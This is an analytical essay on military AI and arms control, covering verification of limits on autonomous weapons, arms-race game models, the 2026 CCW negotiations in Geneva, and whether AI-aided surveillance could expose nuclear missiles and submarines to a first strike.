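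Zachary Kallenborn notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that the difference between an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may be a single software setting. Inspectors could in principle read the software, but Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who favours a ban on autonomous weapons, concedes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces would find this far too intrusive. Even if armed forces allowed inspections, they could upload a different version of the software as soon as the inspectors left.

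Coe and Vaynman explain that intrusiveness is such an obstacle because inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it helps the other side win a war. Sometimes no level of inspection does both. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared inspectors would discover how weak its forces were.

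Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify without exposing military secrets. Cheating is quick and leaves little to see, so inspections would have to be close and frequent. But an inspector who studied a drone's targeting software might learn which vehicles it recognises and which decoys would fool it. Coe and Vaynman also expect secretive states to lose more from inspection, because they have more hidden that inspectors might see. China would probably find it harder than the United States to accept inspectors at its bases.

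*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI make it easier both to check compliance with an agreement and to collect military secrets. Better technology therefore doesn't necessarily help states agree to restraint.

Some scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman respond that domestic hawks can block a deal mainly because acceptable inspections are too weak to satisfy them. Their explanation is plausible for the cases they study, but Altmann notes that governments have sometimes claimed a treaty was unverifiable to avoid admitting they didn't want it.

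### Records of attacks

Altmann's solution is to check how states use their weapons instead of what the weapons can do. He and the physicist Mark Gubrud first proposed it in 2013, and a 2018 working paper from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) sets out the same idea. Every attack by an uncrewed weapon would leave a detailed record, including the video the operator saw, footage of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the names of those responsible. The weapon would keep its own record of when it fired.

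The state would keep these records secret at first. A computer would calculate each record's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but can't be used to reconstruct it. An international organisation would collect the hashes. Months later, when the records no longer had military value, it could ask for some of the records, at random or because an attack looked suspicious. If a record no longer matched its hash, someone had changed it. The control station would also send its hash to the weapon at the time of the attack, as evidence that the two were in contact.

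The scheme would be cheap, since armed forces already record most remotely controlled attacks. But a hash can show only that nobody altered a record later, not that the record was true to begin with or that a state logged every attack. A drone that destroys itself has to transmit its record first, which jamming may prevent. An operator who approves every target within a second would also leave a valid record. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study ways of cheating.

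The delay is also a problem because a state could obey the rules throughout peacetime, switch its drones to autonomous mode on the first day of a war and win before anyone asked for the records. In the repeated game, the value of cheating depends on what the cheater gains before discovery, and a decisive victory could outweigh any later punishment.

Kallenborn would also look for evidence on the battlefield. Drones that react faster than a person could, or hundreds that adapt together to a changing situation, are probably autonomous. Investigators can also examine wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly acted alone, while one without a chip suited to AI probably didn't. But a drone with terminal guidance needs such a chip even if a person chose the target, and military drones may encrypt or destroy their data. These methods could expose widespread violations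 more easily than a few secret ones.

### Guarantees built into chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building compliance checks into the hardware. A tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip could report which rules the chip was following, or block software that broke them. They focus mainly on data centres and describe using such processors in weapons as speculative.

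The owner might replace the chip when war broke out, which would be hard to prevent because unrestricted chips good enough for a small drone are cheap and common. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chip controlled the drone without learning too much about the rest of the drone, and somebody would have to turn phrases like "meaningful human control" into rules a chip can check. A chip that only reports could stop reporting at any moment. One that blocks forbidden software offers a firmer guarantee, but a state that secretly found a way round it would gain a larger advantage, because its rivals would still be obeying the rules.

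Aarne and Petrie also estimate how good detection would have to be to deter cheating in a contest over advanced AI in general. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, of winning a race at 1.5, and of losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is better than cooperating only when the cheater's chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. Quick detection would keep that chance closer to 50 per cent. For a more ambitious state that values winning at 2, however, the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

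### Cutting safety to get ahead

When states can't agree to refrain, the race between them also gives them reasons to test their weapons less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all.

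Suppose two teams both choose safety s, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. Let µ and e both equal 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Because winning is worth s more than losing, this raises the team's expected payoff by about 0.01 × s. The cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers that payoff by 0.005. The two effects balance when s is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

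The risk rises to 80 per cent with five teams and disappears with two teams that care only half as much about who wins (e = 0.5). More surprisingly, if both of the original teams know each other's skill, the risk rises from one half to two-thirds. The better team will then give up as much safety as it must to stay ahead, which is most of it when the other team is close behind.

In the repeated game, by contrast, information makes restraint possible. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues give their teams no way to agree to stop. Inspections that reveal how close a rival is could therefore make a race more dangerous if no deal limits what either side does next.

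The maximum-enmity version of the model is too bleak for most weapons. A lead in small drones, for example, lasts only months, so coming second is much less bad than a disaster. An unreliable drone will also often hurt its owner's troops first. The model is more relevant to a capability that leaders believe will settle the contest permanently.

### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military AI does not meet the usual test of an arms race. That test, which the political scientist Michael Wallace used in 1979, is abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace treated growth of 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation as normal and growth above 10 per cent as an arms race. The United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research in 2020,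 or about 0.7 per cent of its defence budget. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 per cent and that the real contest was over which armed force could adopt AI best.

Scharre is right that this looks nothing like the naval race before 1914, but a test based on military spending could miss a serious competition. AI's share of a budget doesn't show how fast that spending is growing, and cheap drones can change a war without changing a budget much. Companies also do most of their AI research for civilian customers.

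Scharre worries about a security dilemma in which each side automates more just to keep up with the other's speed, until people can no longer control the fighting. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

Leaders who think they are in an AI arms race may take more risks. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that talk of such a race creates dangers of its own. An article in Lawfare, an American law and security publication, objects that the metaphor implies a finish line and makes every policy choice look like a sprint that one side must lose.

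### Weapons too unreliable to race for

The more hopeful argument is that armed forces want weapons they can trust, so they have little reason to rush out bad ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose accidents reduce the payoff of a state that arms by an average of c, whatever its rival does. Arming alone then yields 4 − c, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. If both arm, each gets 2 − c, compared with 1 for a state that refrains alone. Once c is above 1, refraining is better in both cases, so neither state needs a treaty to hold it back.

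This works only if leaders know c, and with a new technology they often don't. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Nineteen of them died in a crash caused by a dangerous airflow effect, and the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of that effect before the crash. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so armed forces can evidently cut corners even without pressure from a foreign rival. They also tolerate accidents more than most civilian organisations do. Accidents caused almost a third of deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020.

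Even an accurate estimate of c could soon be out of date, because AI is improving quickly. A state that refrains only because the weapon is unreliable will arm once the weapon becomes reliable.

### Which game fits which weapon

| Weapon or use | What a state gains by having it alone | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic defence of ships against missiles | Protection, with little threat to others | Neither, since both can have it safely |
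| Terminal guidance during a war | More hits immediately | Prisoner's dilemma with little weight on the future |
| Drones that choose their own targets, fielded in peacetime | A possible advantage in a later war, minus the cost of accidents | Stag hunt while accidents cancel most of the advantage, prisoner's dilemma once they don't |
| AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons | Little, at enormous risk | Stag hunt, for a state confident that it can retaliate |

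Both ICRAC and Altmann would exempt some automatic defences from a ban. This would do little to weaken the ban, because a gun that protects one ship gives other states hardly any reason to arm. But the exemption would have to be narrow, or states could describe almost any autonomous weapon as defensive.

In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders stated that people should control nuclear launch decisions, but the statement did not provide for inspections. Such a promise would help very little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by automating whatever the other does. It can help in a stag hunt, where each side prefers restraint if the other is also restrained, and mainly needs a reason to believe that the other shares this preference. A state that doubts its ability to retaliate may see enough benefit in automation to prefer it even if its rival refrains, and the stag hunt would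 then no longer describe its choice.

Drones that choose their own targets are the hardest case because states' incentives can change as the drones improve. While the drones are unreliable, states give up little by promising not to field them, and modest evidence that others are keeping the promise may be enough. Once the drones work well, the same promise requires verification that nobody yet knows how to provide. Altmann argued in 2024 that states could still ban such weapons before their forces came to depend on them, but that this might cease to be possible within a few years.

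## What negotiations on autonomous weapons have achieved

States have at least once agreed to ban a weapon before it was widely used. In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could blind soldiers from a distance, and the Chinese arms maker Norinco was offering one at arms fairs. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that are needlessly cruel or indiscriminate, adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. China, Russia and the United States all joined the protocol, and states have complied with it even though it has no inspectors.

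The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which campaigners often cite as proof that a ban on autonomous weapons could work, required armies to give up very little. They kept lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling an enemy, and they could usually shoot soldiers who were close enough to blind.

### Why some bans hold

Bans on poison gas have a more mixed record. A declaration of 1899 banned projectiles designed only to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders instead of shells, which arguably respected the wording, and both sides then used gas for the rest of the war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned any use of gas in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Germany, Britain and the United States all stockpiled gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other in battle. Italy used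 it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation probably did as much as the law to restrain the great powers.

The interwar limits on submarines failed. Under rules agreed in 1930 and 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a safe place. To comply, it had to surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it, and it had no room for the people it had to rescue. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

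Anti-personnel landmines fall somewhere in between. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning them, but China, Russia and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave. ThePrint, an Indian news site, listed these withdrawals among the tensions surrounding the autonomous weapons talks in March 2026.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth used cases like these to work out when arms control succeeds. States want a ban when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. They can sustain one when the rule is clear, they can comply with it, breaches are detected and enough of the important countries take part. Formal inspection isn't always necessary if rivals have other ways to see what each other is doing.

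| Weapon | Military value | Clarity of the rule | Would others notice a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | High | Probably, from the injuries | Has held |
| Poison gas | Limited against troops with masks and gas of their own | High after 1925 | Usually | Held between the great powers in 1939–45, failed elsewhere |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Very high | High, but impractical | Yes | Collapsed in war |
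| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate | High | Usually, in time | Most states complied, some have left |
| Autonomous weapons | High where nobody can pick the target in advance | Disputed | Often not | No agreement |

Autonomous weapons would be hard to ban because they are valuable against mobile targets and difficult to define or inspect. Many countries, and some armed groups, could also build simple versions from commercial parts, so a ban would need many members.

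Public revulsion is the one condition that favours a ban. A survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found in 2026 that 94 per cent of British respondents supported international control of AI weapons. But revulsion is usually a response to something distinctive about a weapon, such as the injuries caused by gas or blinding lasers. A person killed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one killed by a piloted drone.

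A narrower ban, covering only machines that select people as targets, would be more workable. It would still allow automatic missile defences, and soldiers could understand it without reading software. But even this ban would be a sacrifice for the armies in Ukraine, which use small drones against infantry every day, and states would have to decide whether it covers attacks on a truck with a driver in it. Scharre and Lamberth also suggest limiting physical features that rivals can observe, such as a drone's size or payload, instead of its software.

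### Talks since 2013

The CCW's members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and first met on the subject in May 2014. A formal group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people, not machines, remain responsible for using them. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, the members failed to agree to start negotiations.

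From 2024 the experts had a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", and they spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years, according to a UN transcript. Their draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the wording the United States preferred with the wording its critics preferred. Switzerland said in 2025 that the draft was already a suitable basis for negotiations. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the text.

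The group adopted its report in September 2026, after American and Russian delegates had weakened it. The group's mandate then ran out, so the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November had to decide what came next. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. It has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty win votes easily in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 6 November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had supported similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024, under the Biden administration.

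On 29 October 2026 the committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Assembly resolutions are not binding, and this one asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which leaves open whether the result would be legally binding.

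Fewer states backed the more demanding proposals. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states at the review conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. About 50 had called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, and only about a dozen backed a one-year deadline. The drop from 163 is partly because the CCW has fewer members than the UN, but that figure still greatly overstates how many governments were pressing for a treaty soon.

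### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the conference, there were two proposals for negotiating a protocol, an addition to the CCW that would be legally binding on the states that accept it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028.

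When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, including who could speak, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected this. The day before, Løvold (2026) had warned in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that a fight over the European Union's right to take the floor could take up a day or more of the conference. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, had already noted that some states used procedure to prevent debate at CCW meetings, and that it was hard to find anyone willing to chair the conference.

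The main dispute was over the wording of the mandate. The fullest account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), from a newsletter by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", for completion by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
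| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The majority made most of these concessions hoping to win over Russia and the United States. By two in the morning the text no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended shortly before five.

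The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The legal news service Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Because the group drafts by consensus, Russia or the United States could block the text, or let it through and then refuse to make it binding.

### What the main powers wanted

Russia argued that existing international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it had said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately using up the time available for negotiation.

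The United States favoured voluntary norms and wanted each state to set its own controls under existing law. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes Russia and the United States as jointly leading the opposition to binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that by the end of the conference diplomats thought American delegates, unlike the Russians, were looking for a consensus text. The Americans had also suggested taking five years to agree a mandate. These accounts are compatible, because a delegation can be constructive about procedure and still want a non-binding result.

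Israel also opposed a binding approach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. In earlier rounds it had argued that existing law was enough and that greater autonomy might make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Maven has so far provided little evidence of these benefits, though it is only targeting software.

China and Ukraine both said they supported or were open to a new protocol. China gives up little by taking this position. Since 2018 it has said it favours a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these as weapons that cannot be switched off and can expand their own abilities beyond what people expected, which hardly any army would want. The ban China described would also cover only use, leaving it free to develop and build the weapons.

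Ukraine's willingness is more surprising, because the country depends on drones to survive. But its forces generally have a person decide whether to attack, so a rule requiring this would change little for them at present, and Ukraine has an interest in siding with its European supporters against Russia. It would find it much harder to support a protocol that prohibited something Russia was doing effectively at the front.

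Several American allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, also preferred a non-binding agreement. The Guardian reported that France and Germany did too, although both had joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have wanted negotiations without committing to the outcome, which is another reason to treat counts of supporters with care.

### Two verdicts on the result

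Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland, who presided over the talks, defended the compromise. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favourably. Tired negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that it was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function.

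Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, told the Associated Press that it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which rarely criticises governments in public, said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

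The Swiss have a point that the new mandate is progress. The experts used to work on "elements of an instrument", and now they are supposed to draft the instrument itself by a fixed date. But this is a small advance after 13 years, and Switzerland itself had wanted proper negotiations. Critics are also right that the conference put off the most difficult decisions, about what to forbid and whether the rules will be legally binding.

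### Looser agreements

States have made faster progress on weaker commitments. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review new weapons for legality, test them properly, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Its terms resemble those of Directive 3000.09, so it added few requirements for the Pentagon at the time. If the rewritten directive weakens those requirements, the United States could fall short of its own declaration.

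A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has lost support. China and the United States both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and China and the United States did not.

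In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more practical agreement, which would cover incidents between autonomous systems. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their warships would keep their distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other. The two navies also met every year to discuss complaints. An agreement for autonomous systems could set out how an unmanned ship should be marked, how it should behave near a foreign vessel, and what that vessel's crew may do if it comes too close. Such rules might have prevented the quarrel over the American underwater drone that China seized in 2016.

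This proposal avoids most of the problems that defeat a ban, because states would not have to give up weapons or reveal their software, and each side would see the other's breaches. It would also do less than a ban, because its rules cover only peacetime encounters. They could keep an accident from starting a war, but they would not slow the race to build the weapons or restrain anyone once a war had begun.

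The most prominent promise of 2026, between the United States and China, is also the vaguest. President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva conference. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account referred more broadly to keeping AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026).

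If an understanding is unwritten, neither side can cite a text when the other ignores it. "Involved" could also describe almost any human role, including that of an officer who switches a Phalanx gun to automatic or someone who releases a swarm of drones and then leaves. At most, each leader learns from the talks that the other is willing to state the principle. That has some value if both already prefer restraint, but American delegates in Geneva remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

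### A treaty without the main military powers

Løvold concludes that states which want rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine ban did the same. In 1996 CCW members agreed only to limited restrictions, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty 14 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on later weapons treaties, says states could negotiate one on autonomous weapons in about 15 months.

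The landmine treaty influenced some countries that didn't join it. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, though it had its own reasons, and it sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. A related treaty against cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area, also affected business. Textron, the last American company making them, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing falling orders and the political climate.

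The same pressure would be weaker for autonomous weapons, because companies that make cameras or small computers, unlike those that make cluster bombs, often don't know what their customers will do with them. Russia's V2U drone had an American-designed computer despite sanctions on such sales. Treaty members could have more influence as allies of countries outside the treaty. If European states promised not to assist with autonomous attacks, the United States might have trouble flying some of its drones from European bases. That would require governments such as Britain's to take part, which Britain has so far resisted.

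Such a treaty would do little to reduce the fear that drives China, Russia and the United States. An American planner worries about Chinese drones, and a promise by Austria and Brazil doesn't make those drones less likely. States near Russia might hesitate to join for the same reason that five of them left the landmine ban.

A treaty could still matter later by giving the great powers a rule to adopt when it suits them. The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975, but in 1943 President Roosevelt promised that it would not use gas unless an enemy did so first, and it kept that promise for the rest of the war. Its enemies also had gas, and its commanders thought they could win without it.

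## Whether AI can expose nuclear forces to a first strike

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons before it can fire them. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and the means of commanding them. Johnson thinks AI will make counterforce easier, or at least make nuclear powers think so. Modern weapons can already destroy almost any nuclear missile whose location the attacker knows, so the argument is mostly about whether AI can find hidden missiles.

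### How nuclear forces survive today

Nuclear powers keep their long-range missiles in silos, on large trucks called mobile launchers, and in submarines. Satellites can easily see a silo, which is an underground concrete tube with a heavy lid, but only a very close explosion will destroy the missile inside. A nuclear explosion a few kilometres away can wreck a mobile launcher, so in a crisis it leaves its garrison and hides in a forest or tunnel. A missile submarine is also fragile once an enemy finds it, but it can stay under water for months.

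Russia and China use all three and also have nuclear bombers. The United States has no mobile launchers, partly because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their roads, and Britain relies on submarines alone. Variety helps because an attacker must solve several different problems at once.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the podcast 80,000 Hours that an attacker could prevent retaliation in three ways. It could destroy the victim's weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles after launch. In practice it would probably need some of each.

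### How close to perfect an attack must be

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 0.95 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
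| 95%, independently | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99%, independently | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9%, independently | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9%, but with a one-in-ten risk of a shared flaw that cuts it to 50% | 5.1 | 81% |

Even a 95 per cent chance of destroying a launcher is hard to achieve. The attacker must detect the launcher, identify it, track it, get a weapon to it and hit it. If each of these five steps works 99 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works only about 95 per cent of the time.

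The last row of the table shows what happens when errors are not independent. For example, the attacker's software might recognise launchers by the heat of their engines. If the defender found out and covered the engines, the software would miss many launchers at once. The average number of survivors is about the same as in the first row, where errors are independent and a few launchers almost always survive. But with the shared flaw, the attack usually destroys every launcher, and one time in ten about 50 survive.

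Better sensors and missiles cannot raise the attacker's chance of success above 90 per cent in that case unless they remove the flaw. The attacker may not know whether the risk of a flaw is one in ten or one in three, and a model trained on the wrong data could report high confidence and still be wrong about every launcher.

### Silos and accurate warheads

The American political scientists Lieber and Press make the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They calculated that a warhead from a land-based American missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an over 74 per cent chance by 2017. For warheads from submarines, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent.

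An attacker can improve these odds by aiming two warheads at each silo. In 1985 both would have failed 21 per cent of the time (0.46 × 0.46), leaving 42 of 200 silos intact. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo, both fail 4 per cent of the time, leaving eight.

A third warhead aimed at the same silo used to add little, because if the first narrowly missed, its explosion threw up a cloud of dust that could destroy later warheads for about 20 minutes. Accurate warheads rarely miss, and a missile that breaks down makes no cloud, so Lieber and Press argue that attackers can now use three or more per target. If the missiles were 80 per cent reliable, three warheads per silo would leave fewer than two of the 200 silos, and with more reliable missiles the model predicts that none would survive. Attackers can also reprogram spare missiles within minutes to replace those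 that fail at launch. A newer fuse corrects for small errors in aim by adjusting the height at which the warhead explodes.

Accuracy might also make leaders less reluctant to attack, because it lets smaller weapons destroy the same targets and kill fewer people. In a simulated strike on five hardened sites in North Korea, fallout from ten large warheads killed millions of people, while twenty very small bombs that exploded above the ground killed about as many as a conventional operation would.

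These calculations leave out the victim's response. A missile from across the world takes about half an hour to arrive, and the victim can launch its silo-based missiles in that time if its warning system works and its leaders decide quickly. Lieber and Press acknowledge that their model shows a trend more than it measures the vulnerability of any real arsenal. Most of the improvement came from better guidance and fuses, not AI. Silos were already losing much of their protection before modern machine learning, so the hidden weapons matter more.

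### Tracking mobile launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Aircraft often reached a launch site after the missile truck had left, and Iraq used decoys.

Satellites are now far more numerous. In the late 1980s, two French imaging satellites could photograph a given place once a day. According to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), the American company Planet can do so six times a day with 21 small satellites, and plans to do so up to 30 times a day. Each French satellite cost $200 million, compared with less than $5 million for one of Planet's. Radar satellites can also take images at night and through cloud, and newer processing lets them detect moving trucks.

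Lieber and Press tested how well radar satellites and drones could monitor North Korea. If the United States and its allies shared data from all their military radar satellites, they could get a useful satellite pass as often as every 24 minutes. Drones with radar, flying outside North Korean airspace, could watch 54 per cent of the roads. Adding stealthy drones inside the country, which could inspect suspicious vehicles within five minutes, would raise the coverage to 97 per cent.

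AI would mainly help by combining these sources. Software could link a truck in a radar image to its departure from a known missile base an hour earlier, a nearby radio transmission and a stop beside a tunnel. No team of analysts could check every vehicle this way. In Ukraine, combining satellite images with other intelligence has already cut delays from days to hours or even minutes, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence*.

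The sequence can fail at identification. Suppose a large country has a million trucks on its roads and the software mistakes only one in a thousand for a missile launcher. It would produce 1,000 false targets alongside the 100 real ones. Tracking vehicles from their bases reduces the number of false targets, but whenever the software loses a vehicle in a tunnel or a city, it has to identify it again.

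Tracking can also fail between identification and impact. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher travels 16 kilometres between satellite passes and 20 during the flight of a long-range missile, so a warhead aimed at its last known position could easily miss. The attacker could send corrections to the missile in flight, but Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explains that American nuclear weapons generally avoid relying on outside signals because an enemy might corrupt them. An expert told him "we'd be in there in a minute" if enemy weapons accepted such updates.

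Armed drones already near the launchers could attack sooner. But they would have to get past air defences, which is far harder over Russia or China than over North Korea, and an attack by hundreds of drones would warn the victim before all its launchers were destroyed. Autonomous drones that search for launchers without a radio link would be less vulnerable to jamming, but they would still have to get past air defences and would still give warning.

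Press warns against testing each sensor alone and declaring it inadequate. The United States would watch launchers for years in peacetime, learn their routes and habits, and practise following them whenever they left base. He is right that this makes the search much smaller, but a crisis may change those habits, and a state that suspects surveillance can reserve some launchers and routes for wartime.

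### Following submarines

Radar and light do not travel far through seawater, so navies mostly search for submarines by sound. Submarines are hard to hear because they are very quiet and the sea is noisy. Nuclear submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other.

Missile submarines have not always been safe. During parts of the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had placed microphones on the seabed. The Soviet Union learned of the problem in the late 1960s but took more than a decade to solve it, partly by keeping its submarines in protected seas near home.

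AI could help a modern navy track a submarine by picking out its faint engine noise, matching that with a small magnetic disturbance and predicting where the submarine will go next. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests that satellites could also take radar images of the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and use lasers to search the upper 200 metres of the sea. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

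The satellite methods work only in some conditions, and lasers need clear weather and clear water. A single sighting soon goes out of date, because a submarine moving at a quiet five knots could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres after one hour and 9,700 after six. The attacker therefore needs continuous tracking, but today's underwater drones have limited endurance and struggle to communicate without revealing themselves. A nuclear submarine can outrun most of them, although it makes more noise when it does.

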